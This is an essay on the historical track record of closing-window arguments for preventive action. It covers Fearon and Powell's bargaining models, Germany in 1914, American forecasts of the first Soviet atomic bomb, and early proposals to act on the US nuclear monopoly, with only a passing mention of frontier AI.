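# The Track Record of Closing-Window Arguments in Technology Strategy

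## What a closing-window argument claims

A closing-window argument is the claim that one side has a lead in something powerful, usually a weapon or a technology, and must use it now because the lead will soon end. Germany's military leaders reasoned this way before the First World War. As the political scientist Jack Levy recounts in *Preventive War*, they were confident that they could win a one-front war against Russia for years to come. But Russia was reforming its army and modernising its railways, and they feared that by 1917 Germany might not be able to win a two-front war against Russia and its ally France. They concluded that it was better to fight before then.

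After 1945 some Americans argued in the same way about their country's atomic monopoly. Versions of the argument later turned up in disputes over government control of cryptography and over secret software flaws, and people now make it about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. What the argument recommends varies a good deal, from a war to an export ban to a faster research programme. Its form is much the same each time, and it has five premises:

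1. We are ahead.
2. The lead will end at about a stated time.
3. We can convert the lead into something lasting.
4. Waiting or bargaining would leave us worse off.
5. Acting will not itself shorten the lead or provoke something worse.

Whether a side is ahead, and for how long, is a question of fact. The lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. A window estimate is a forecast of when the lead will end. Anyone can check it afterwards against the date the rival caught up, provided that nobody interfered with the rival in the meantime.

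Conversion means turning a temporary lead into an advantage that outlasts it. The claim that this can be done is separate, and a long lead does not establish it. If a country is three years ahead in some weapon and does nothing with it, the lead will be gone after three years. To keep an advantage, the country would have to destroy the rival's programme, extract a treaty, or build on the weapon in a way the rival cannot copy. The strongest form of the claim is that the lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

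It is easy to bias the comparison with waiting by treating waiting as doing nothing. Levy noted in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that a state that expects to fall behind can look for allies or try to revive its industry, although he suspected that great powers dislike trusting others with their long-term security. The premise about provocation covers everyone else's reactions. An attack may bring third countries into the war, and a crash programme may persuade a rival to start one.

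### Prevention, pre-emption and two kinds of window

Preventive action is taken now against a threat expected later. Levy's example is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Pre-emptive action is a first strike against an attack that is about to come, and his example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in 1967. A state that pre-empts may not want a war but thinks it has no choice, whereas a state acting preventively wants war soon to avoid a worse one later. The political scientist Scott Silverstone, in the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War*, attributed the preventive motive to "fear of the future" and argued that only pre-emption can count as self-defence.

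People often confuse preventive war with pre-emptive war, which gives preventive war some of the legitimacy of self-defence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns of "pre-emptive war" in the period before one state builds a superintelligent AI system. On the definitions above, a war to stop a rival from finishing such a system would be preventive, unless the rival was also about to attack.

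A window of opportunity is the period in which a side can still use its lead. A window of vulnerability is a period in which a side fears that a rival's lead would leave it exposed. German planners saw a window of opportunity before 1917 and a window of vulnerability after it. The decline in these arguments is always relative, so a country whose forces are growing every year can still see a window closing if its rival's forces are growing faster.

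### Why a rational actor might accept the argument

Bargaining theory offers the best reason to think a closing-window argument can be more than a form of panic. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so if both know the odds, there should be some division of the stakes that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fail to settle on such a division. One of his answers was a commitment problem, in which a side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength once it has it. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell extended the idea to coups, civil wars and other costly fights.

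Two periods are enough to show the arithmetic. Each period has a stake worth 1. The declining side would win a war now with probability $p$, and a war in the next period with probability $p-\Delta$. Fighting reduces its payoff by $c$, once, and the winner keeps the stake from then on. A payoff in the next period is worth $\delta$ times the same payoff today, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

Fighting now is worth

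$$p + \delta p - c.$$

Now suppose that the declining side waits. The most that the rising side can give it today is the entire stake, 1. In the next period the rising side is stronger and will concede only enough to make war not worth the trouble, which is $p-\Delta-c$. Waiting is therefore worth at most

$$1 + \delta(p-\Delta-c).$$

The terms in $\delta p$ cancel, and fighting now is better when

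$$\delta\Delta > (1-p) + c(1-\delta).$$

On the left is the fall in the odds of winning, discounted because it lies in the future. On the right, $1-p$ is what the declining side gives up today by gambling on a war when it could have had the whole stake in peace, and $c(1-\delta)$ is the price of bearing the cost of war now and not later. (The formula holds as long as $p-\Delta-c$ is not negative, since the rising side cannot offer less than nothing.)

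If $p=0.8$, $\delta=0.9$ and $c=0.3$, the right-hand side is $0.2+0.03=0.23$, so $\Delta$ must exceed $0.23/0.9$, or about 0.26. A side with an 80 per cent chance of winning today therefore does better to fight now if it expects its chances to drop below about 54 per cent. Fighting now is worth 1.22 to it, while waiting is worth at most 1.18 if its chances will fall to 50 per cent. If they will fall only to 60 per cent, waiting can be worth as much as 1.27, and a rival that offers enough can prevent war.

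The cost of the war has suspiciously little effect on the threshold. Raising $c$ from 0.3 to 0.4 moves it only from 0.256 to 0.267. This is because the stronger rival is assumed to bargain the declining side down to what it could get by fighting in the second period, so the declining side bears the cost of war whether or not it fights. If the later settlement instead matched the odds, giving the declining side $p-\Delta$, then $\delta\Delta$ would have to exceed $(1-p)+c$. With the same numbers, the threshold would more than double, to about 0.56.

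The length of the future matters even more. Fearon's own model has endlessly many periods, and his condition for war is $\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rising side's chances before and after the shift and $c_B$ is the declining side's cost of fighting. Rewritten from the declining side's point of view, this is

$$\delta\Delta > (1-\delta)\left[(1-p)+c(1-\delta)\right],$$

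which is the two-period condition with the right-hand side multiplied by $1-\delta$. With $\delta=0.9$ the threshold is a tenth of what it was, about 0.026. A fall in the odds from 80 per cent to 77 per cent would justify a war. One period of generosity now has to make up for worse terms in every period afterwards, and a one-off cost of 0.3 is small change beside an endless stream of stakes worth 10 in all.

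Powell objected to this feature in a related model by Fearon, where the losses from fighting become negligible relative to the stakes as the two sides grow more patient. He preferred to assume that war destroys a fixed fraction $d$ of everything in dispute. For very patient sides, the condition then becomes $\Delta(1-d)>d$, so if war destroys a fifth of the value, the odds must shift by more than 0.25. His general rule is that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the stakes after subtracting what each side could secure by fighting. The decline must be fast as well as large, because during a slow decline the rising side can keep compensating the other in instalments.

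So with the same $p$, $\delta$ and $c$, a shift of three percentage points can be enough for war, or a shift of fifty can be too small, depending on how long the future is and who gets the better of later bargains. I would not apply any of these thresholds to a real government, and neither Fearon nor Powell offers one for that purpose.

In Fearon's model, the declining side can have a reason to attack without malice or error. It attacks because it dislikes the peace it will later have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked. Fearon also found that the rising side can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, since that removes the reason to attack it.

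The model supports only the premise about waiting and bargaining, and it does so by assuming the others. In the model, both sides know the size and date of the shift. The winner keeps the stake for good, so conversion is certain. No third country joins in, and the attack affects anyone's later strength only through victory or defeat.

### Hidden programmes

In Fearon's model, power shifts on its own. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, pointed out that most large and rapid shifts come from a state's decision to invest in arms, which it could choose not to do. If an adversary can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace holds. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence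 that a programme exists.

Debs and Monteiro applied the theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, disputing the common view that misperception and irrationality caused the war. In a reply on the blog The Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake identified the delay between investment and result as the main novelty of their model. In the model, new arms change the odds only after a lag, and that lag is the window. Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear programme. By Debs and Monteiro's logic, a government can reason correctly from what it knows and still go to war over a window that never existed, so good inspection and intelligence matter at least as much as good strategy.

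### What political scientists found in real cases

The motive is common. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy, who sums up the motive as "better now than later", could think of no case in which it was enough by itself to produce a war, so he prefers to treat it as one cause among several and to avoid speaking of "preventive wars" as a type. Taylor's claim also covers only wars, which leaves out states that saw themselves declining and did not fight, such as Britain when the United States overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century.

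Levy argued in 1987 that the motive for preventive war should be stronger when a state is declining faster, expects to end up further behind, thinks war is more likely to come anyway, and has a better chance of winning now with bearable losses. On conversion, he later argued that the gain from a preventive strike may be too brief to justify the risk if the rival could rebuild within a few years. People tend to take larger gambles to avoid a loss than to make a gain, which favours acting, but an elected leader faces the consequences of a war at once and can leave those of delay to a successor.

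Richard Ned Lebow took up the empirical question in *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984). Levy pointed out that Lebow's comparison dealt more with states that enjoyed a favourable military balance than with states that feared losing one. A government with no wish to fight may leave an advantage unused for decades, then become reckless when it believes it is about to lose that advantage. A record of unused advantages is therefore rather weak evidence about how states act when a window is closing.

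Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, doubts that most of the windows exist. In teaching notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, he calls them "common in perception, rare in reality", and quotes Bismarck's remark that preventive war is like suicide from fear of death. In his book *Causes of War*, he similarly claims that shifts in relative power, and most of the other dangers he studies, seldom arise today, but that policymakers often wrongly believe in them. His test cases are the two World Wars, the Korean War and the Middle East war of 1967. Because these are all wars that happened, they can show leaders acting on imagined windows, but not what share of all perceived windows were imaginary.

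Van Evera's account of when a window is real holds up better than any frequency. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) considers a side that outnumbers its rival two to one and later is outnumbered two to one. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to conquer, the reversal matters little, because neither side could conquer the other before or after. If an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's strength, the side that could have conquered its rival can now be conquered. A lead is worth hurrying to use only if it is large enough to accomplish something, and leaders who overrate the ease of conquest will see windows in ordinary fluctuations.

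The belief that a window is closing also causes harm in itself. Van Evera's notes list haste among the effects. Governments cut negotiations short, and rivals have no time to give a clear warning. Promises also lose their value, because a side that expects to be weaker later assumes its rival will break them.

### Germany in 1914

The German case illustrates most of this. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said in 1912 that he thought war unavoidable and "the sooner the better", a remark Levy cites as typical of the fatalism of the time. Someone who thinks war is certain has only its date left to choose, and no longer considers waiting in the hope that peace will last.

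The bargaining problem was real. Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, feared that a stronger Russia would back Slav nationalism in the Balkans and so threaten the empire's stability at home. Russia might have promised restraint to avoid a war, but Fearon argues that nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was strong, so it was hardly worth proposing. He does not say that this logic produced the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the July crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, but fear of Russian growth made them much more willing to risk a Russian refusal.

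They also gave some thought to provocation. Levy notes that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, insisted that Russia mobilise first, because he worried about Britain's reaction and believed that the German Social Democrats would vote money only for a defensive war. Britain entered the war anyway. Germany defeated Russia, which by then was in revolution, and made peace with it in March 1918. Eight months later Germany lost the war in the west, and Austria-Hungary, whose survival had been one of the reasons for taking the risk, broke up.

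Nobody can say with much confidence whether the estimate of 1917 was accurate, because the war destroyed the Russian army it described. Levy also asks why Russia's leaders took a confrontational line in 1914 when they could have waited, if Russia was going to be so much stronger in three years. They may not have seen the shift that the Germans saw, or domestic politics may have outweighed it.

### Three questions for any case

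**Was the estimate right?** Answering this means comparing the date people gave at the time with the date the rival caught up. The comparison works best where the leader did not act on the argument, or acted but did not stop the rival. Where action changed the rival's course, as in 1914, it may be impossible to tell whether the estimate was right, and its advocates should get neither credit nor blame for it. An estimate can also be right about the date but wrong about the lead, if what the rival achieved was less useful than people had feared.

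The record should include what urgency was used to justify, including proposals that governments rejected, since a rejected proposal still shows where the reasoning led. It should also allow for the possibility that the urgency was a pretext. Levy warns that a state may start a war for gain and then present it as a necessary response to a rising enemy. The same suspicion is reasonable when an agency says a closing window requires giving it a power it has long wanted.

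**Did the predicted harm follow?** A window can close on schedule without causing the predicted harm. Britain lost its lead over the United States, for example, but the two countries did not go to war over it.

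## Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, dropped two on Japan in August, and was the only country with the weapon until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. During those four years, American generals, scientists, senators and intelligence analysts forecast when the monopoly would end, because military and diplomatic plans depended on the answer. They had to consider only one rival and one technology, which their own country had already built. Their forecasts are the easiest window estimates in this history to check, because many gave a number of years and the exact date of the Soviet test is known.

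The test is imperfect because the United States interfered with the Soviet programme, though without attacking it. It joined Britain in buying up foreign uranium, and it restricted exports of equipment. The shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet Union down, so without the interference the Soviet bomb would probably have come even earlier.

### The forecasts against the date

*How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Gordin, collects the forecasts in the table below. The ratio is the actual wait divided by the forecast wait. A ratio of 1 would mean the forecast was exact, and a ratio below 1 means the bomb came sooner than forecast.

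On 20 September 1948, the CIA gave mid-1953, about 4.8 years away, as the probable date of the first Soviet test. The test came after 0.94 years, so the ratio of actual to forecast time was about 0.20. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress on 18 October 1945 that the Soviet Union might need six years. It took 3.86 years, a ratio of 0.64.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Years to the test | Ratio |
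|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project | 28 Sept 1945 | about 10 years | 3.9 | 0.39 |
| Groves | 9 Oct 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 3.9 | 0.78 to 0.19 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | 18 Oct 1945 | 6 years | 3.9 | 0.64 |
| Groves | 29 Nov 1945 | 15 to 20 years, more likely 20 | 3.7 | 0.25 to 0.19 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, Republican senator | 10 Dec 1945 | perhaps 2 years | 3.7 | 1.86 |
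| Vandenberg | 18 Apr 1946 | not more than 5 years | 3.4 | 0.67 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | about 3.2 | about 0.6 |
| J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of Los Alamos | 14 Apr 1948 | not "for a long time to come" | 1.4 | no figure |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1 May 1948 | at least 4 years, perhaps after 1970 | 1.3 | 0.33 or less |
| CIA | 20 Sept 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 probable | 0.9 | 0.53 and 0.20 |
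| William Laurence, journalist | 6 Nov 1948 | about 4 years | 0.8 | 0.20 |

Almost everyone expected the Soviet Union to take longer than it did. The exceptions were Vandenberg's first forecast, which was too short, and that of the Nobel laureate Irving Langmuir, who told Congress in the autumn of 1945 that the Soviet Union would need two and a half years. It took about 1.5 times as long as Langmuir predicted. Vandenberg's second forecast set an upper limit, and the Soviet Union built its bomb within that limit.

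The ratio penalizes the same error more heavily when the forecast was made closer to the test. A forecast of mid-1953 would have scored about 0.5 in October 1945. The same date scores 0.20 in September 1948 and 0.04 in July 1949, although the miss is just under four years each time. In calendar time, Szilard's date was about two years late and Laurence's a little over three. Still, a forecaster in 1948 had three more years of evidence than one in 1945 and ought to have done better.

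The CIA's forecasts became slightly less accurate over time. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, CIA historian Steury (2005) traces them from October 1946, when analysts expected the first bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they thought a bomb doubtful before 1953 and almost impossible before 1951. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible, and they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified papers for the National Security Archive, found the same estimate in a paper dated 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it.

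The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, then told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". That is roughly fair for mid-1950, the earliest date his analysts had given, but they were wrong by nearly four years on mid-1953, the date they had called most probable. The committee's chairman read the mid-1953 estimate into the record, and a Republican senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Forecasters who give both an earliest and a probable date can defend themselves by citing whichever was closer, so the table scores both.

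### Uranium and reactors

Groves was pessimistic about the Soviet bomb project partly because a purchasing body, the Combined Development Trust, had secretly secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium for the Americans and British, mostly from the Belgian Congo. But few people had ever looked for uranium, which was used mainly in pottery glazes until the discovery of fission in 1938. The Soviet Union did have a shortage, though it was much less severe than the Americans thought. Gordin calls uranium the bottleneck of the Soviet project, and Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, compared with 50 per cent or more in the best ores under American control. By 1946, however, the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals, of which Western analysts had no direct evidence.

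They did have indirect evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure metallic calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while total American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. Chemists could use calcium of that purity to separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much of it. Steury says the quantity implied as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

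In June 1947 American analysts accepted that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But by their estimate, Soviet uranium reserves could not supply the reactors, so they concluded that the programme was going badly. They should have treated the calcium as a reason to doubt that estimate. Their worst-case forecast was much more accurate. They reckoned that if the Soviet Union had only a small pilot reactor in June 1947 but went on at the American pace, it could have a bomb in January 1950 at the earliest, only four months after the actual first test.

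In July 1948 the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) reported to Truman that earlier figures for Soviet uranium reserves had been too low. It therefore raised the number of bombs expected by 1955, to at most 20 if the first came in 1953 and at most 50 if it came in 1950, but did not change the forecast date of the first bomb.

The Americans also misjudged which type of reactor the Soviet Union was using. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs a material to slow down its neutrons, and the practical choices were heavy water and very pure graphite. By July 1949 the Americans had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme and had heard nothing about Soviet graphite. If the Soviet Union had relied on heavy water alone, it could not have made enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. But it used a graphite reactor in the Urals. According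 to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, had told Stalin in 1946 that graphite would be quicker.

The analysts did not rule out graphite, and they had noticed a chemical plant that looked as if it could extract plutonium, so they kept mid-1950 as the earliest date. They also believed they were being cautious. A State Department note circulated with the July 1949 estimate, eight weeks before the Soviet test, explained that military planners used these figures and "place a premium on being safe", so the estimate assumed that the Soviet Union would solve its remaining problems fairly quickly.

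### Spies and published secrets

CIA analysts believed, until at least 1950, that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from spying on the American project. Groves knew more than anyone about the leaks but, as far as Gordin can tell, left them out of his forecasts. Soviet intelligence had obtained about a thousand pages of relevant material. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately passed on the most valuable point, which was that a plutonium bomb has to implode. Plutonium is easier to get than highly enriched uranium, but it will not work in the simple design that fires one lump of material into another. Explosives have to squeeze it inwards from all sides, as they did in the first Soviet bomb.

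Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, the first test might have come between August 1950 and August 1951, and the forecasts by Szilard (October 1951) and by Bethe and Seitz (1951) would have been very nearly right. The CIA's forecast of mid-1953 would still have been about two or three years too late, so espionage explains only part of its error.

Gordin thinks espionage mattered less than people assume, because the Americans published so much. The Smyth Report, an official history of the project, came out in August 1945. Its censors let through whatever a well-equipped laboratory could work out for itself in a year or two. Soviet scientists translated the report and distributed it widely. They also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, which American scientists had not known when they began.

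### Soviet industry and Stalin

Before the war was over, Groves asked American manufacturers what they thought of Soviet industry. *(W)Archives* (Houghton, 2014) describes their answers. In May 1945 an official of DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford, recalled that the mechanics at an ammonia plant the company had built in Moscow were so poor that they let machinery "pound itself to death". On 1 June four executives spoke to the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy. The vice president of Union Carbide thought the Soviet Union would need ten years to build a plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion. The president of Westinghouse estimated three years for an electromagnetic plant if the Soviets could use captured Germans. DuPont's president said that a plant like Hanford would take them at least four or five years if they had the basic plans.

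The Hanford figure was the relevant one because the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, while the ten-year figure was for a plant that bomb did not require. The Soviet Union tested the bomb 4.2 years after that meeting, by which time it had built both the plant and the bomb. Groves nevertheless went on to predict twenty years. In June 1948 he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union would have needed more than a decade even if the United States had sent it every blueprint on the day Japan surrendered. He added that the drawings would have weighed over 230 tons. According to Houghton, Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build a bomb.

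Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, meaning that Groves assumed the Soviet Union would build the bomb the way the Americans had. Gordin is less critical of Groves, because the obstacles Groves listed, including ruined industry, scarce uranium and the needs of civilians, were the ones that most delayed the Soviet programme. But Groves did not account for Stalin's ability to take resources from a hungry population without facing unrest, send prospectors across Central Asia, and strip factories from the countries his army occupied.

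Groves did take the level of Soviet effort into account. In September 1945 he allowed five years for the industrial work if the Soviet Union made a major effort, and seven to ten at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told Congress that the time would depend on how "all-out" the effort was. Over the next month he moved towards the slow end, even though the decision lay with Stalin, a dictator who had just seen his main rival destroy two cities. The memorandum to Truman in July 1948 included a report that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. That could mean the programme was in trouble, or that Stalin was about to push it harder.

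### What "having the bomb" meant

"Having the bomb" could mean knowing how to make one, having a working reactor, having tested a device, having a stockpile, or being able to drop one on an enemy city. Gordin found that most forecasters never said which they meant. Vandenberg's two-year forecast, for instance, was for the Soviet Union to "work out this atom science", which is much easier than building a bomb. If he meant only the physics, his forecast was not too early.

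According to Burr's notes, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and produced them in quantity from 1953. A forecast of a sizeable arsenal for mid-1953 would therefore have been about right. This does not excuse the CIA's forecast, because its memorandum of September 1948 referred to the first test. But the distinction between a first test and a deliverable arsenal matters for measuring the American lead. In August 1945 the United States could build atomic bombs and drop them on cities within the same month. The Soviet Union took four years to produce a single explosion and about six to have a few bombs it could deliver.

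Vague forecasts also let the armed services choose the date that suited them. The newly independent Air Force, which would carry the bombs, favoured an early Soviet date, while the Navy, which feared that atomic weapons would make it obsolete, favoured a late one, and both could find evidence. These preferences probably explain little of the official error, however, since Air Force intelligence agreed to the joint estimate of mid-1953 in July 1948, along with its counterparts in the Army and the State Department.

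### Five years from now

By 1946 the usual forecast was that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in "five years." People who said this in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, and Gordin argues that it gradually came to mean five years from whenever one was speaking. Five years from Hiroshima was August 1950, only a year after the actual test, but by the summer of 1949 the same forecast had moved to the summer of 1954.

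The estimate persisted for several reasons. Forecasters could apply it to different achievements at different times without noticing the change. It was a comfortable compromise between two years and twenty. It also seemed well supported because so many well-informed people gave the same figure, though their reasons differed and sometimes contradicted one another. Finally, nobody in Washington knew which year to count from. The Soviet Union had begun work on a bomb in 1940, restarted in 1943, and begun in earnest in 1945.

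A constant forecast can be reasonable if the event is equally likely to happen in any year. If the average wait is five years, a forecaster would always expect to wait another five. But the same forecaster would put the chance of a test within two years at about a third, whereas in July 1948 the CIA called a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible". The chance of a test also rises as a bomb programme proceeds, because its builders have to find ore, run a reactor and extract plutonium, and each year spent on these leaves less to do.

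Gordin thinks the CIA's forecasts also stayed five years ahead, since 1950 was five years after 1945 and 1953 was five years after 1948. The agency's earlier papers make this doubtful, because its analysts had already named 1953 as the end of their range in October 1946, when it was seven years away. They kept that date for three years while evidence accumulated that the bomb would come sooner. The public made a different mistake by repeatedly moving its expected date later.

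Simply assuming that the Soviets would take as long as the Americans had, about three and a half years, would have produced a better forecast than nearly everyone made. Three and a half years from August 1945 is early 1949, half a year before the Soviet test. The method's accuracy would have been partly luck, because the only other precedent was Germany, which never built a bomb, and no country since has built one faster than the Americans did.

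### Why secret knowledge did not help

Groves gave some of the worst forecasts even though he had access to everything the Americans knew, while Szilard, Bethe and Seitz did better with less access. Gordin explains this partly by what each group knew best. Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, considered the industrial work the hard part. The physicists thought the secret was the physics, which they did not consider very difficult. They also knew Soviet colleagues such as Lev Landau and Igor Tamm from before the war and respected them, whereas American officers and diplomats tended to have a low opinion of the Soviets they had dealt with.

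Secrecy also protected bad arguments from criticism. Groves expected the Soviets to need a long time because he had cornered the uranium supply, but he could not tell Congress that, so he talked about the difficulty of the engineering. A geologist who heard the real reason might have asked how thoroughly anyone had searched for uranium in the Soviet Union, which covered a sixth of the world's land.

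The pattern has exceptions, though. Laurence had seen less than Groves, yet his 1948 forecast was no better than the CIA's. Bethe was an insider who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. The physicists were right, but their reasoning was partly wrong, because the Soviet programme met many of the delays that Groves had predicted and overcame them by force.

Bad organisation made the forecasts worse. Truman abolished the wartime intelligence service in September 1945, and the CIA was not created until two years later. Western governments had no agents inside the Soviet Union. The CIA office responsible for forecasting the bomb wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them on the Soviet atomic programme. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton's later book argues that American atomic intelligence worked well against Germany because Groves controlled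 all of it, and failed against the Soviet Union because it lacked such control. Central control would presumably have brought the calcium and uranium figures together sooner, but it would also have given more weight to Groves, who was predicting that a Soviet bomb would take twenty years.

### Was the error typical?

Researchers disagree about this, and their terms are easy to mix up. The Soviet case counts as an underestimate in these studies because forecasters underestimated the programme, expecting the bomb to take longer than it did.

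*Misunderestimation* (2006), a study of sixteen of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons, finds that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published a later version in 2014 as *Misestimation*. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, a profile of Montgomery, puts the number of overestimates at nine, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. The main cause was policy, as estimates of a country's programme tended to become more alarming when relations with that country worsened. By the study's count, the underestimate of the Soviet programme was unusual.

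Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, found almost the reverse. He calculates that American and British estimates during the Cold War were right well over 90 per cent of the time, and that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons. About 80 per cent of the testable ones were correct, but accuracy was poor in the late 1950s and good in the 1960s.

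The studies measure different things. Montgomery and Mount judge the record on each country's programme, Bollfrass counts individual estimates, and the 2021 study covers intentions, which were hardly in doubt in Stalin's case. None of their percentages measures how far off a forecast date was, and together they don't support a general rule that intelligence agencies lean one way. Bollfrass's more detailed findings are more useful here. Analysts did worse on large and complicated programmes, and better where international inspectors had access. The Soviet programme was enormous and no foreigner inspected it, so it was very hard to assess on both counts.

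China's first bomb suggests that one of the mistakes of 1949 could recur. The Jewish Policy Center's *America's Nuclear Nightmares* recounts that the CIA learned from aerial photographs in 1964 that a test site at Lop Nor would be ready in about two months. Its analysts still thought China would lack the material for a bomb until mid-1965, because they expected the material to be plutonium from a small reactor at Baotou. The bomb China tested in October 1964 used uranium. As with Soviet heavy water, the analysts had based their date on a source of material they knew about, but the material came from another source. This time they knew about the test site, and American officials announced the test a few weeks in advance.

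### A window shorter than expected

The American monopoly lasted four years, which was shorter than nearly everyone had forecast. Someone who predicted this in 1945 would have been right, and would have contradicted the best-informed man in the country. People who distrust closing-window arguments often suspect that the window is longer than its advocates say, but most of these forecasts overestimated its length. Their record therefore does not by itself support a policy of patience.

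Estimates that were too long also influenced American officials. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the industrialists' evidence helped convince the Interim Committee in June 1945 that the United States was three to ten years ahead in production facilities. At the committee's meeting the day before, most of those present had wanted to protect the monopoly for the time being, although they accepted that it could not last. A few days later, Truman and his Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, agreed that they might later win concessions from the Soviet Union in return for technical information. That information would lose value as the Soviet Union got closer to building its own bomb. A government that expects its lead to last ten years can hold out for larger concessions, but if the lead lasts only four, it may have nothing left to trade.

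None of this shows that advocates of preventive war were right to believe that using the monopoly would work. But the surprise of the first Soviet test led analysts to overestimate Soviet capabilities after earlier underestimating them. By early October 1949, a little over five weeks after the Soviet Union's first and only test, Air Force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States and return home.

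## Proposals to act before the nuclear lead was lost, 1945 to 1964

While American officials guessed how long their atomic monopoly would last, other people argued about what to do with it. Some wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, while others wanted to threaten an attack and hoped that would be enough.

### Ultimatums and attacks

In October 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States lead a confederation armed with atomic bombs and invite the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviets still refused after time to reflect, he thought war would be justified, and added that a pretext "would not be difficult to find". The threat had to come early because it would lose most of its force once the Soviet Union could retaliate with atomic bombs of its own. He believed that only a world government could prevent atomic wars and that Soviet leaders were the main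 obstacle to one. Britain had jailed Russell in 1918 for campaigning against the First World War, and he had later supported the appeasement of Hitler, which he now regretted.

People still argue over whether Russell advocated preventive war. Nigel Lawson, later Britain's finance minister, heard him speak at Westminster School in November 1948. He remembered Russell calling for a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union got the bomb, because otherwise a war far worse than either world war would come sooner or later. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, replied that Russell had made war conditional on the Soviet Union persisting in its aggressive policy. Lawson answered that Russell expected it to persist. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* sides with Griffin, arguing that an ultimatum, unlike a decision to attack, gives the rival a way to avoid war.

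That difference matters morally, but it matters less strategically. An ultimatum works only if whoever issues it is willing to fight if it is refused, and Russell wrote in a 1948 letter to an American correspondent that the Soviets would probably refuse.

The mathematician John von Neumann set no conditions for attacking the Soviet Union. He reportedly said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The quotation comes from a magazine article published after his death, so it is better evidence of his reputation than of a detailed plan. Winston Churchill, then in opposition, told the House of Commons in January 1948 that the best chance of preventing war was to bring matters to a head and reach a settlement before it was too late. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study written for the Pentagon, groups Churchill with Russell among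 those whose reasoning pointed to preventive war.

The American diplomat George Kennan had already given the best reply. He argued in 1947 that Soviet leaders thought history was on their side and so were in no hurry, which made waiting much safer than the advocates assumed. He also warned that public threats could leave Moscow unable to back down even if it wanted to. Russell never answered him. Albert Einstein, who wanted a world government as much as Russell did, proposed founding one without the Soviet Union and letting it join later.

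Military officers reached the idea for a different reason. They expected bombers to get through any defence, so they thought the only protection was to destroy the enemy's bombers on the ground. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces this reasoning to General Orvil Anderson, who had helped write the official survey of the bombing of Japan. The survey proposed that if an enemy built a force meant to destroy the United States, this should itself be treated as an act of war. Attacking that force would then count as self-defence.

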